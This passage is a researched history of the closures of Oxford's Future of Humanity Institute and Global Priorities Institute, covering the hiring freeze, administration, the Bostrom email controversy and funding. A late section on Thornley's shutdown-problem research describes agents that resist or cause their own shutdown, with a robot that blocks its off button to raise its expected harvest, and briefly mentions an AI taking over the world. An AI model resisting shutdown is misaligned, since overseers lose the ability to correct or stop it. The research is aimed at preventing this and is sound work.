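The chair of the Board repeated this statement in an email to all philosophy students, told them where to find support and promised a meeting on racial equity later in the term. Students pressed the Faculty to do more, and one black student told Cherwell that the department seemed to be protecting Bostrom more than its black students. This is the only episode in the dispute that the Faculty discussed publicly at any length, and it concerned Bostrom's conduct rather than how FHI was run.

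The University suspended Bostrom during the investigation and, according to Ough, barred him from contacting his colleagues or doing any FHI work. A former colleague told Ough that Bostrom was "an extreme stickler for rules", which suggests that he obeyed the ban. His staff wanted to know what would happen to the institute, but the University would not discuss it with them because it considered this a matter for the director. For up to seven months, FHI had nobody who could speak for it to the University.

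The investigation into Bostrom ended in his favour on 10 August 2023. The University wrote that it did not consider him to be a racist or to hold racist views, and that it believed his apology was sincere. It was also encouraged by his "deep and meaningful reflection" and his efforts to educate himself. The only public text of this finding is an excerpt that Bostrom added to the end of his apology, with at least one passage left out. The finding is compatible with the University's earlier condemnation, which was about the contents of the email, not Bostrom's beliefs in 2023. He returned to his duties at an institute that had been under a freeze for almost three years.

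### Plans to save the institute

FHI's senior staff looked for a way out throughout this period. Ough describes four plans but doesn't date them or say how far most of them got.

The most modest option was to appoint a chief executive to manage FHI while Bostrom continued to direct its research. This would have addressed the criticism that he neglected management and relations with the University. But the Faculty would still have controlled hiring and contracts, and FHI would have needed its consent even to create the new post, unless an existing staff member took the job.

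Two other plans would have given FHI a new host within Oxford. One was to join a college. Colleges govern themselves, so this might have taken FHI entirely out of the Faculty's control, but Ough does not name a college that was willing to have it. The other was to transfer to Physics, which FHI discussed with the department. FHI staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy had sabotaged the transfer, but Ough reports this only as a suspicion. A physics department might have hesitated without any sabotage, because FHI was a group of philosophers and AI researchers with a difficult administrative history and a suspended or recently suspended director.

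The last plan was to leave the University, as the governance team had done. The staff were reluctant because they valued their association with Oxford, which helped persuade governments and other academics to take an institute with unusual interests seriously. The researchers who had stayed through the freeze were presumably those who valued it most. Their reluctance left FHI in a weak position, since the Faculty could let the contracts run out while the institute looked for a better arrangement.

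A centre could leave the Faculty on good terms, at least if it had an endowment. The Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, FHI's former neighbour, reported that its Japanese benefactor and the vice-chancellor signed an agreement in February 2024 to make it an institute within the Humanities Division, "independently of any faculty".

### The closure

According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, the Faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. Sandberg writes that the Faculty announced the decision at the time, so the staff had some months' notice. But Hammond told Ough that he learned of the closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker came to his desk in Trajan House and told him he would need to give back his computer. Hammond said this did not surprise him because it was typical of how Oxford was communicating with FHI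 by then.

Sandberg deposited his final report in Oxford's online archive on 12 April 2024, and FHI closed on 16 April. Bostrom was in the Alps, working on a book. He told Ough that the closure was a relief, because he had expected the Faculty to "let us bleed out". The remaining staff and some friends met in a pub for what they now call FHI's wake. In his eulogy, Ord called the institute's closure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. He then put the closing statement on FHI's website.

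The University told the Oxford Times, a local newspaper, that it regularly considers the best structures for its academic research as part of its governance, and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It recognised FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field" and said that researchers elsewhere in the University were likely to continue the work. It sent Ough the same text in reply to his questions.

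In the other statement, which appears in Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, the University said it had taken "the difficult decision" to close FHI, which it described as a research centre in the Faculty of Philosophy. It again praised FHI's contribution and thanked the research team. The University did not mention the freeze, the contracts, the email or money in either statement. The phrase "best structures" suggests an organisational reason, but the University did not say what was wrong with the existing structure or why closing FHI was better than moving it.

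Bostrom told Ough that the reason the University gave was that it lacked the operational bandwidth to manage FHI. He said that he asked whether the email had played any part, and the University told him it had not. Oxford has not contradicted him, but his is the only public report of that conversation. The explanation fits what Sandberg writes about the Faculty's limited capacity for hiring. However, it fits the years of rapid growth better than 2024, because by then FHI was much smaller and should have needed far less administration.

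In a statement to the Guardian, Bostrom blamed "a pressure to conform" and "death by bureaucracy". He added that most of FHI's researchers were by then not philosophers, although the institute still belonged administratively to the Faculty of Philosophy.

The Faculty of Philosophy's own publications add very little. Its list of officers for about 2023–24, FHI's last year, includes a Vice-Chair of the Faculty Board for Research Centres, Edward Harcourt, but the Faculty has not explained what part that office played in the closure. In the Faculty's magazine, *Oxford Philosophy 2024* (2024), Coope looked back on the academic year in which FHI closed but did not mention FHI. She welcomed new colleagues, praised a conference in Athens on the ethics of AI, and thanked the Uehiro Foundation for the gift that had made its centre independent.

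## Who or what was responsible for the Future of Humanity Institute's closure?

Oxford has never said publicly why FHI had to close, beyond its remark about the "best structures" for research. Former staff have offered many explanations, and several could be true together, as Ord implied when he called the closure "overdetermined". Any explanation has to cover both the freeze on hiring and fundraising in 2020 and the refusal in late 2023 to renew the remaining contracts. Events after 2020 can help explain only the refusal, and the freeze would probably have ended FHI eventually even if nothing else had gone wrong.

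### Slow and rigid administration

FHI's staff mostly blamed Oxford's bureaucracy. In his final report, Sandberg describes a joke unit of measurement, "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails, or about 26 hours at five minutes an email. One of FHI's administrators needed that many emails to get a small grant into the institute's account at the Faculty of Philosophy, after the funder and the University had both approved it. Carrick Flynn, a law graduate who worked in FHI's administration, confirmed in an online discussion of the report that he was the administrator and that the number was not exaggerated.

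The University had already approved the money, so the remaining steps, such as opening the account, were probably mostly the Faculty's responsibility. The story therefore supports Bostrom's complaint about the Faculty in particular, as well as the general complaint that Oxford is slow. But nobody has published the emails, and some may have been about information that FHI itself had to supply.

Hiring caused similar frustration. FHI could hardly ever appoint senior researchers from other disciplines, and Sandberg writes that it was also hard to appoint anyone without a conventional academic career, such as a postdoctoral post at an elite university. In some cases, he writes, this practically stopped FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. A former member of Bostrom's team told Ough that FHI once lost a new recruit because the Faculty moved so slowly. There were sometimes exceptions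 to the hiring rules, as when Dafoe, a political scientist, joined in 2017.

The most serious complaint dates from the pandemic. FHI's researchers set up a COVID-19 forecasting project that advised officials in several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. Jan Kulveit, who led it, told Ough that he wanted to produce medium-range forecasts for the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. A philanthropic funder offered to pay, but the University found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. Governments had other forecasters, so it is hard to say how much difference it would have made. But the offer seems to have come before the freeze, since the second wave had not yet arrived, and it shows that Oxford's ordinary procedures could stop a project that had both a funder and a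 capable team.

These complaints are believable, but they don't explain the timing. Oxford's administration was slow throughout FHI's nineteen years, and FHI grew for most of them. GPI worked under the same Faculty and lasted fifteen months longer. Slow procedures can delay a centre's appointments indefinitely, but in 2020 somebody decided to forbid them.

### How FHI managed the relationship

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran FHI's administration in the early 2010s and became the founding executive director of a sister institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, is much more critical of Bostrom. Ough quotes his remark that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In the online discussion of Sandberg's report, someone asked whether "garden variety incompetence" at Oxford was to blame. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had dealt with the Faculty for four years, replied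 that he expected Bostrom's incompetence in managing the relationship had contributed more than anything else to the outcome.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also thought he had partly rescued FHI's relations with the Faculty and the Oxford Martin School while he was there, at least for a time. If so, those relations were already in trouble several years before Timpson became chair and the largest grants arrived, and they could improve when someone worked on them. He thought FHI could have fixed its administrative problems in those years, but it praised staff for working absurdly long hours instead of changing a system that plainly did not work. He conceded that hostility on both sides may have made repair impossible later on.

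Ó hÉigeartaigh said that Oxford behaved very badly at times, although not much worse than one would expect of such an old and large institution, and that Bostrom had chosen to work there and had gained from its reputation. Flynn was blunter in the same discussion: "FHI died because Oxford killed it." Both men had dealt with the Faculty on FHI's behalf, so neither view is easy to dismiss. Ó hÉigeartaigh's account is most useful for the early years, because he left long before the freeze.

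Owen Cotton-Barratt made related criticisms from inside FHI in his resignation letter of August 2021. Ough, who has read the letter, describes it as gentle in tone but serious in content. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership, but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and was reluctant to put effort into communicating with his staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the University, and that the institute had suffered as a result.

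Cotton-Barratt addressed the letter to Bostrom and shared it with FHI's staff and some of its allies. It then reached the Faculty, though not through him. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well-meant but "a bit of a facepalm", and that it "set us back administratively by about a year". The letter came too late to cause the freeze, but it may well have prolonged it, because the Faculty already doubted FHI's management and could now read the same doubts from the person who had built the Research Scholars Programme. Bostrom's remark also implies that he thought FHI had been making some progress with the Faculty until then.

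Sandberg accepts much of this criticism in a section of his report headed "Where we failed". He writes that FHI did not invest enough in university politics and social contact to form a stable relationship with its Faculty, and that it several times made "serious missteps" with other parts of Oxford because it misjudged how they would receive a message. He recommends finding friendly local people who can translate between the two cultures. This is probably the most reliable evidence of FHI's failings, because Sandberg was loyal to Bostrom and believed that bureaucracy had suffocated the institute, so he had no reason to invent faults on FHI's side.

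Bostrom's way of working made such failures likely. He worked at night and spent half of each year in Montreal with his family. These habits may have helped him write *Superintelligence*, but they left him few chances to have lunch with the people who approved FHI's positions.

### The case for the Faculty

The Faculty has not publicly defended itself, but it could make a strong case. It was the employing authority for most of FHI's staff, so it was accountable for matters that seemed trivial to people at FHI.

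According to Ough, staff got into trouble for using Gmail instead of the University's email system. Oxford has a legal duty to protect personal data, such as emails about a job applicant or a colleague's illness, and to search its records when someone makes a freedom of information request. Both duties are hard to meet if staff keep their correspondence elsewhere. When FHI staff listed threats to the institute in 2019, ten people voted for the risk that too much of its research would end up in private Google documents. They were worried about losing readers, but the University could not see those documents either.

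Staff also travelled without risk assessments. These are a nuisance for routine trips, but if a researcher falls seriously ill abroad, the employer may have to arrange care and bring them home, and its insurer may ask whether anyone had considered the risks. Ough reports that FHI bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the Faculty had to pay the monthly charges. The sum was tiny, but a lapse like this may reasonably make a host doubt whether a centre can manage a £13.3m grant.

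FHI's working hours were a much more serious problem. Sandberg's report includes a tribute in which Bostrom praises Tanya Singh for working 21 or 22 hours a day "for weeks at an end". Flynn confirmed the hours in the discussion of the report, and said that such sacrifices later had terrible consequences for the health, family lives and sometimes careers of FHI's administrators. British law generally entitles workers to eleven hours' rest in every 24. A head of department who learned that a centre depended on 22-hour days would have good reason to stop it from growing until it had enough administrators.

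Another problem was that by 2020 a board of philosophers was responsible for research on pandemics and machine learning that few of its members had the expertise to judge. FHI then asked its main donor to lobby the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. The Faculty could fairly reply that FHI wanted the University's name and legal protection without the supervision that came with them.

This case supports strict conditions on FHI much better than it supports a freeze lasting more than three years. The Faculty could have required a qualified chief operating officer, proper records and a limit on new posts, and lifted the freeze when FHI complied. The Faculty may have tried something similar, since it allowed occasional exceptions, but no one has described such an offer. The freeze also made Singh's workload, one of the worst problems, harder to reduce, because FHI could not freely hire people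 to share it. That workload came partly from Oxford's own procedures.

### An institute too large for its host

Sandberg attributes FHI's closure mainly to its growth. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), an essay on his personal website, he compares Oxford to a coral reef of old institutions built on top of one another, with holes where fish can hide. FHI "grew too big for its hole" and had to either stay exposed or enlarge the hole, which upset its neighbours. Bostrom had used a similar image in a 2018 poem that praised the "spaces and hiding places" in Oxford's inefficiency. That same year, he accepted a grant that made it impossible for FHI to go unnoticed.

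The dates fit this explanation better than any other. FHI grew quickly from 2017 until the pandemic, and the freeze followed within a year. Ough writes that FHI had become larger than the Faculty that housed it. He gives no figures, and the comparison may depend on whether one counts all the philosophers with college posts. FHI also attracted more money and attention than the Faculty.

FHI's short contracts meant that each of its posts took an unusual amount of administrative work. A department with 60 permanent staff who each stay for thirty years has to fill about two posts a year. A centre of 40 people that loses about eleven a year, as FHI might have done at its peak, has to fill eleven a year to stay the same size. On these rough numbers, FHI could have given a small faculty office several times as much recruitment work as a larger group of permanent philosophers, before counting growth,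 interns or visitors.

Bostrom made a similar comparison to mock the Faculty, telling Ough that its idea of hiring was to appoint someone to teach ancient philosophy and replace them when they retired forty years later. The caricature is unkind, but an office designed for that pace would struggle with FHI even if everyone in it wished the institute well.

Growth also gives some support to the reason Bostrom says the University gave him, that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. FHI could have paid for more administrators, but that would have solved only part of the problem. The Faculty would have had to hire them through the same slow process, and its head would have remained responsible for what they did.

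This explanation is incomplete, because by June 2022 FHI had shrunk back to its 2017 size, which the Faculty had tolerated. If size had been the only objection, the Faculty could have relaxed the freeze then and kept a small institute. It let FHI go on shrinking, so by then it must have had some other reason or lost interest in keeping the institute.

### Different standards of worth

The Faculty may not have thought FHI's research worth the trouble. Niel Bowerman contrasted cited papers in prestigious journals with ideas that could improve the world. This difference in standards was real, and it grew as less restrictive funding meant FHI no longer had to write for academic readers. A don from another department told Ough that Oxford's philosophers "didn't have much regard" for the institute.

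A philosopher might have had trouble assessing the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) because much of its work was in other fields. Its website lists about sixty key papers, chosen by former staff, on subjects that include AI, pandemics and the search for extraterrestrial life. Only three appear under "Ethical Theory" and two under "Moral Uncertainty". A committee of philosophers could judge those five with confidence, but it would have needed to consult other departments about many of the rest. FHI's admirers see the list as an extraordinary record, though one sceptic in the discussion of Sandberg's report thought a similar list was very short for an institute that had run for almost two decades.

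Some people who knew FHI's work well doubted its quality. Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, told Ough that much of the research was poor and may have harmed people's understanding of global risk. She objects to sorting existential risks into separate categories such as AI, pandemics and climate change, and would rather study the actors and institutions that produce all of them. On this view, a researcher worried about pandemics should study both better masks and why societies tolerate factory farms that breed new diseases. FHI usually replied that such work was legitimate but unlikely to bring quick results, especially from a small institute.

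Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, was more generous. He told Ough that FHI's early picture of a single AI system breaking out and taking over the world now looked outdated because many different systems were appearing, but he thought it harsh to call this a mistake. He also credited Bostrom and FHI with doing serious research to back up their fame. Sandberg admits in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* that FHI's shared view of the world may have needed "more constant challenge".

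None of these critics spoke for the Faculty, and its own assessment of FHI's research is not public. Low regard for that research would explain why nobody there fought to keep the institute, but it doesn't explain the freeze well, because academics who think little of a colleague's work don't normally stop them from raising money. Low regard matters more in combination with the administrative burden. A head of department might accept far more extra work for a centre that raised the department's standing among philosophers than for one whose achievements were valued outside philosophy.

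### Scandals and critics

The freeze began about two years before FTX collapsed and more than two years before Bostrom's old email became public, so neither the fraud at FTX nor the email can have caused it, though newspaper reports of the closure gave both a lot of space. Someone who advised on a review of FHI's position within Oxford has also written that the review, which looked at various options for the institute, took place before the controversy over the email.

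Those events could still have decided how the dispute ended. At the start of 2023 FHI was small and frozen, but it had some money, a famous director and several plans for leaving the Faculty. Bostrom's suspension then removed the person who would have had to negotiate those plans. A college or another department that took FHI in would have had to explain the decision to its students, only months after the Faculty Board had called the language of the email "abhorrent". Any hope of FTX money to support the institute outside Oxford had already gone. The scandals quite possibly did most of their damage by making a rescue harder, even if nobody mentioned them when the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts.

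Bostrom says the University told him that the email had played no part in the closure. He had little reason to make this up. But the University had just ended its investigation in his favour, and it would have been awkward to admit that the email had led to his institute's closure. The denial is therefore only moderate evidence against a direct link. The timing is also inconclusive. The Faculty made its decision within a few months of Bostrom's return in August 2023, but it may have been waiting for the investigation to finish, or the contracts may have been due to end.

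Critics of longtermism argue that the problem extended beyond one email. Émile Torres, who found the email, called FHI's work a "noxious ideology" and "eugenics on steroids", as Cherwell reported. *End of the Future of Humanity*, in Biopolitical Times, described effective altruism, longtermism, genetic enhancement and transhumanism as "an interlocking bouquet of pernicious ideologies". Transhumanism is the movement to radically improve human bodies and minds through technology. The Center for Genetics and Society, which publishes Biopolitical Times, campaigns against some uses of genetic technology.

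The critics can cite a good deal of history. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and FHI's first large subject was human enhancement. In 2014, he and Carl Shulman published a paper on selecting embryos for cognitive ability. Torres saw the email and the apology as confirmation that a hateful kind of eugenics had motivated the project.

That conclusion goes much further than the evidence. The case for preventing human extinction doesn't depend on anyone's views about genes or race, and many people who worked on extinction risk at FHI had no part in the enhancement research. Bostrom's defence of parental choice over embryos raises real ethical questions, but it is very different from the state programmes that most people mean by eugenics. The critics do have a fair point about leadership, because an institute that claimed to think on behalf of all humanity needed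 people to trust its director, and many readers of the email no longer did.

There is no sign that these arguments changed anyone's mind in the Faculty. Torres affected FHI's fate in a more practical way, by finding the email, which led to the apology and then the suspension. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told Ough that Oxford had a "weird beef" with effective altruism that seemed to come from personal grudges, but this is one person's impression. The Faculty also housed GPI, which was just as close to effective altruism, so the connection alone cannot have been enough to close a centre.

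### Money

FHI's closure was not due to its funders abandoning it. Sandberg reports that "a large part" of the £13.3m grant of 2018 remained unspent, but he doesn't say how much. An anonymous participant in the online discussion of his report estimated that FHI had at least £10m in the bank in 2020. That is probably too high, at least for this grant, because by January 2021 Open Philanthropy had committed only $12.3m of the grant, or roughly £9m, and FHI had already been spending for more than two years.

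A rough calculation gives a more plausible figure. FHI's 2017 budget suggests a cost of about £50,000 a person, so forty people would have cost about £2m a year. If FHI was at full strength from mid-2018 to the end of 2020 and paid for everything from the large grant, it would have spent about £5m and had £4m left. Other grants almost certainly paid some of the salaries, which would have left more. Roughly another £4m of the award was still uncommitted.

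With about twenty staff, £4m would have lasted around four years, until the end of 2024. FHI was therefore probably solvent when the Faculty decided not to renew its contracts, although nobody outside Oxford knows how much FHI had left then or when it had to spend it by. If the grant was about to expire, the Faculty could have truthfully said that it had no secure income for new contracts, but its own ban on fundraising would have been a large part of the reason.

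### What the evidence supports

Several points are reasonably certain. The freeze came before FTX's collapse, the email and Cotton-Barratt's letter. FHI had millions of pounds it could not use, and it lost at least one important project because of Oxford's procedures. FHI also neglected its hosts for years, and its most loyal historian is among those who say so.

The most likely account is that FHI's relations with the Faculty were poor but tolerable while it was small. The grants of 2017 and 2018 then brought a burst of short-term hiring that the Faculty's office could not handle, and the Faculty did not much admire FHI or trust it to follow the rules. FHI had few friends in the Faculty to argue for a compromise, and the freeze slowly emptied the institute. The scandals of 2022 and 2023 removed what was left of FHI's bargaining power, but they probably did not start the closure. Bostrom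 and his colleagues had their best chance to prevent the closure before 2020. After that, the Faculty held most of the power, used it to let FHI run down, and has never explained why.

It is much less clear whether the Faculty meant to close FHI from the start. Former staff believe the freeze was a deliberate attempt to throttle the institute. It could equally have begun as a temporary measure by an overworked office during a pandemic and lasted because nobody had a reason to end it. The Faculty Board's 2020 minutes would probably show which is right, if they record the terms of the freeze and any conditions for lifting it. Other records could show why the talks with Physics failed, when the large grant was due to end, and whether anyone raised the email in late 2023. Anyone can request such records under freedom of information law, but Oxford may withhold personal information and some internal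 advice.

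## How did the Global Priorities Institute work, and why did it close?

GPI and FHI had the same host Faculty and main funder, and they shared a building from 2021. FHI published in whatever form suited an idea, but GPI's founders chose instead to try to get work on unusual questions into the leading philosophy and economics journals. GPI closed after seven and a half years, although it had no public quarrel with the Faculty.

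### Unusual questions in ordinary journals

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) formally opened in early 2018, though its co-founder William MacAskill gives the date as 2017 on the *Nonprofits* page of his website. On its home page, GPI said it gave priority to contributions "unlikely to be otherwise made by the normal run of academic research". Its researchers therefore had to find questions that academics had neglected and then get academic journals to publish the answers.

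GPI published research agendas so that any philosopher or economist could see which questions it considered open. Hilary Greaves and her colleagues issued one in February 2019, and by the end GPI had separate agendas for philosophy, economics and psychology. GPI's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) starts with the long-term future. Its opening topics include welfare, things that might matter besides welfare, and how to make decisions when one is unsure even about ethics.

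The agendas left room for exploration. In its early years GPI spent a significant part of its research time looking for good projects, usually in small working groups. A year-long pilot on political institutions, for example, ended with three promising topics, including how a democracy could represent people who do not yet exist. FHI also worked on questions at this stage, but GPI went on to turn the results into articles that specialists could referee.

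An article usually began as a working paper, a draft that researchers put online for comment before a journal publishes it. The Global Priorities Institute's *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022* reports that in one year its researchers wrote seven new working papers, sent seven papers to top journals and had two accepted. Outside authors added eight papers to the series. The publication list that the Global Priorities Institute left on its website when it closed makes it possible to follow seven of the papers in that update:

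| Working paper | Year in the series | Status when GPI closed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "Tough Enough?" | 2020 | *Synthese*, 2022 |
| "Simulation Expectation" | 2021 | *Erkenntnis*, 2024 |
| "Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification" | 2021 | *Philosophers' Imprint*, 2024 |
| "The Scope of Longtermism" | 2021 | *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, forthcoming |
| "Dynamic Public Good Provision" | 2021 | working paper |
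| "Doomsday and Objective Chance" | 2021 | working paper |
| "Do Not Go Gentle" | 2021 | working paper |

Journals had published three of the seven papers and accepted a fourth. The other three were not necessarily worse, since they may have been under revision or never been submitted. Even the successful papers took two to four years or more, as long as many research contracts last, so a young philosopher could easily leave GPI before their work there appeared in print.

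Over its lifetime, GPI did well by this standard. Its closing list includes ten papers that its staff wrote or co-wrote in four of the most prestigious philosophy journals: five in *Noûs*, two each in *Ethics* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, and one in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. Papers in the most famous economics journals came mainly from affiliates with jobs at other universities, such as Maya Eden in *Econometrica* and Charles Jones in the *American Economic Review*. The list slightly overstates the institute's output because it includes a few papers by staff from before they joined.

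Some of these papers criticized ideas that GPI had started from. GPI initially focused on longtermism, but David Thorstad argued in "The Scope of Longtermism" that the best choice is only rarely the one that is best for the far future, partly because people often do not know which of their options would have large effects on it. He also argued against the idea that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Sandberg thought that FHI's shared view of the world may have needed more challenge, which Thorstad provided at GPI.

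### A network outside Oxford

GPI was small, with 15 full-time researchers at the end of 2021, compared with about 40 staff of all kinds at FHI's peak. It put much of its effort into working with academics elsewhere. In 2020–21 it ran three online workshops for 118 philosophers and 61 economists from outside GPI, and a four-week programme in which 26 early-career researchers each worked on a paper with advice from GPI. It held 20 workshops in all, as well as annual lectures in memory of Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher who made obligations to future people a central topic in ethics, and Tony Atkinson, an economist who studied inequality.

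The Global Priorities Institute's economics side had predoctoral posts, research jobs for people who plan to apply for a doctorate. The institute lists 14 placements for people who held them, including Stanford, Chicago, MIT and the London School of Economics. Within a university, these posts have an advantage over FHI's two-year scholarships because economists everywhere know what a predoctoral fellow is and what should come next.

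GPI also had prominent academic supporters of a kind that FHI lacked. GPI's *Our team* page lists an advisory board with the philosophers Peter Singer and Onora O'Neill and the economist Michael Kremer, a Nobel laureate. John Broome and Jeff McMahan, also on the board, had both held Oxford's senior professorship in moral philosophy. Anyone in the Faculty who doubted that GPI's work was real philosophy could ask a colleague who knew it well.

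In its update at the end of 2021, GPI warned that this strategy could make its research too "ivory-tower", with more attention to what interested academics than to what donors and charities needed to know. It planned more direct contact with decision-makers and short summaries of its papers. One of its economists, still a doctoral student, wrote in the discussion below the update that his research on when philanthropists should spend their money had already led the charity Founders Pledge to start a fund that invests donations for the future.

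GPI had a reasonably clear idea of what it hoped to help achieve within fifty years, but it mostly measured its progress by counting papers. It began designing better measures in 2021, then suspended the project when its research manager resigned. This suggests that GPI, like FHI, had very little administrative capacity to spare.

### The shutdown problem

Elliott Thornley's research on how to switch off an AI system illustrates what GPI's method could achieve on a speculative subject. FHI researchers and others had worked for years on why a system with a goal might resist being switched off. An obvious remedy is to reward the system for shutting down, but too large a reward gives the system a reason to get itself shut down instead of working.

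In a Global Priorities Institute working paper, Thornley asked for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

A simplified case shows why these conditions are hard to combine. Suppose a harvesting robot could face any of these outcomes:

- *S*: someone switches it off tonight, with half the field done.
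- *L₁*: it works until tomorrow night and finishes the whole field.
- *L₂*: it works until tomorrow night and finishes most of the field.

A useful robot prefers *L₁* to *L₂*. To leave the button alone, it should have no preference between *S* and either of the longer outcomes. Decision theorists usually assume that an agent's preferences are complete, which means that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or values them equally. On that assumption, the robot must value *S* equally with both *L₁* and *L₂*. If its preferences are consistent, it must then value *L₁* and *L₂* equally, so it doesn't care whether it finishes the field. A robot that does care must therefore have a preference between *S* and at least one of the others, and in some situations that preference gives it a reason to interfere with the button.

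Thornley proved three theorems that make the difficulty precise. They suggest that agents meeting a few innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the button being pressed, even when they must give up something else they value to do so. Patience makes the problem worse, because agents that give more weight to the future will give up more now to control whether they have one. The theorems are about idealised agents, so they do not prove that any particular AI system will behave this way. Designers can use them to see which conditions they would have to abandon to avoid the problem.

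Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to give up completeness. Designers would train an agent to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. It could prefer *L₁* to *L₂*, but would have no preference between a short run and a long one, and would not value them equally either. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of running for a shorter or longer time.

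Suppose the robot has a 50% chance of shutdown after one day, when it will have harvested 10 tonnes. Otherwise it works for two days and harvests 20. It could block the button and cut the chance of an early shutdown to 1%, but the effort would reduce its harvest by one tonne however long it runs.

| | Harvest if it runs one day | Harvest if it runs two days | Chance of running two days | Expected harvest |
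|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 20 | 50% | 15 |
| Block the button | 9 | 19 | 99% | 18.9 |

An ordinary agent that maximises the expected harvest blocks the button, because doing so raises that harvest from 15 tonnes to 18.9. Thornley's agent ignores how likely each run length is and compares only runs of the same length. Leaving the button alone yields 10 tonnes rather than 9 in a one-day run, and 20 rather than 19 in a two-day run. The agent therefore does not give up a tonne to block the button, but it still works hard, since it prefers 20 tonnes to 19.

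This proof applies only to an agent that already has such preferences. Thornley and four co-authors tested whether training can produce them, using very simple agents that moved around small grids. They reduced the reward for run lengths that an agent had already chosen often, and the agents learned to pursue their goal well while choosing between lengths at random. These agents were far simpler than a large commercial model, so the result may not carry over to one.

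The paper with the three theorems appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, and the one with the experiments went to the Technical AI Safety Conference in 2025. Thornley's two papers on his proposed solution were still working papers when GPI closed. It makes sense that the statement of the problem reached a journal first. A referee who thinks dangerous AI is science fiction can still check whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, and decision theorists have argued about those assumptions for decades. The claim that the problem matters is much harder to referee, and GPI's method allowed Thornley to publish without settling it first.

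### Money and directors

According to EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*, an entry in the wiki of an online forum for effective altruists, GPI started with £2m from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2m from two private donors. Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute* gives £2.41m for that first grant, but this includes a supplement from August 2019. The money was for three early-career researchers, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars. Open Philanthropy later made five more awards:

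| Date | Award | Stated period or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | £2.41m | five years |
| April 2020 | $3.30m | more early-career researchers |
| June 2021 | £2.39m | four years |
| August 2022 | £2.01m | two years |
| February 2023 | £2.07m | operating costs |
| October 2023 | £2.40m, in two grants | operating costs |

The listed Open Philanthropy awards to GPI total about $17.6m, nearly as much as the $20.4m the foundation lists for FHI. But GPI received the money in instalments of similar size over almost six years, whereas more than half of FHI's came from a single award in 2018. GPI could hire a few people at a time, and the Faculty never had to absorb many new posts at once.

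Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for funding the institute changed over the years. In 2018 it cited its interest in supporting effective altruism. In 2021 it described the purpose as growing the community of people who study humanity's long-run future, and from 2022 it made the awards as part of its work on global catastrophic risks. The institute, which studied how to compare all causes, thus depended increasingly on a budget for one group of causes.

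Greaves, an Oxford philosophy professor, directed GPI until 2022. Eva Vivalt, a development economist, then took leave from the University of Toronto to run it. She wanted more empirical research, a larger network of economists, and new work on psychology and AI. In late 2024 she announced that she had resigned for personal reasons and that Adam Bales, a philosopher at GPI who works on AI, would be acting director.

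### A closure without an explanation

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025. GPI wrote on its final web page that interested researchers would continue many threads of its work, and invited readers to sign up for news of any successor. It gave no reason for closing, and neither the Faculty, the University nor Open Philanthropy appears to have given one publicly. Effective Ventures, the charity formerly called the Centre for Effective Altruism, shared offices with GPI and passed on some of its grants. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) notes only that GPI has "ceased operations".

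Even people close to the institute's work seem to have said little about the closure. In *barkbellowroar's quick takes*, a pseudonymous forum user was surprised that nobody had mentioned it, given how much GPI had done to make effective altruism a respectable academic subject. Those who replied discussed which sympathetic groups remained in Oxford but did not say why GPI had closed.

A lack of funding is one obvious possible reason for GPI's closure. Open Philanthropy's last published grant to GPI dates from October 2023. A year later, a reader of GPI's new research agendas noted this online, adding that GPI had not run its fellowship for doctoral students that year and seemed to have stopped hiring postdoctoral researchers. Vivalt agreed that funding was less freely available than before and that this called for some different decisions, but she called the reader's picture misleading. She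 wrote that GPI had other funders, that its grants could pay for activities many years ahead, and that the dates in Open Philanthropy's database did not match when GPI applied for or received money. She had cut back the fellowship mainly because it took so much of the researchers' time and because most of its benefit came from a few outstanding participants. The reader apologised and withdrew the point.

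Vivalt did not address the remark about postdoctoral hiring, although she had said she would not correct every inaccuracy. If hiring had stopped, the reason may have been a shortage of money or a plan to close. The four-year award of June 2021 would have ended at about the time GPI closed, so the two might be connected, but Vivalt's warning about reading too much into the dates applies here too.

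The totals don't show whether GPI ran out of money either, because nobody has published what it actually spent per person. Open Philanthropy's awards were worth roughly £14m, and private donors had promised £2m. The 2018 grant paid for five people and their office for five years, or about £96,000 per person each year. If GPI averaged 15 staff at that cost for seven and a half years, it spent £10.8m and had about £5m left. It would have had nothing left if each person cost £142,000 a year, which is possible after several years of inflation and with bigger offices.

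GPI was also losing a useful partner in Effective Ventures, through which Open Philanthropy had sent its February 2023 grant and part of its October 2023 award. In November 2023 the trustees of Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) decided to turn all the projects under its legal umbrella into independent organisations, and they expect the charity itself to wind down. This probably made GPI's administration harder, but it can hardly have forced the institute to close, because Open Philanthropy sent the rest of the October money through the University.

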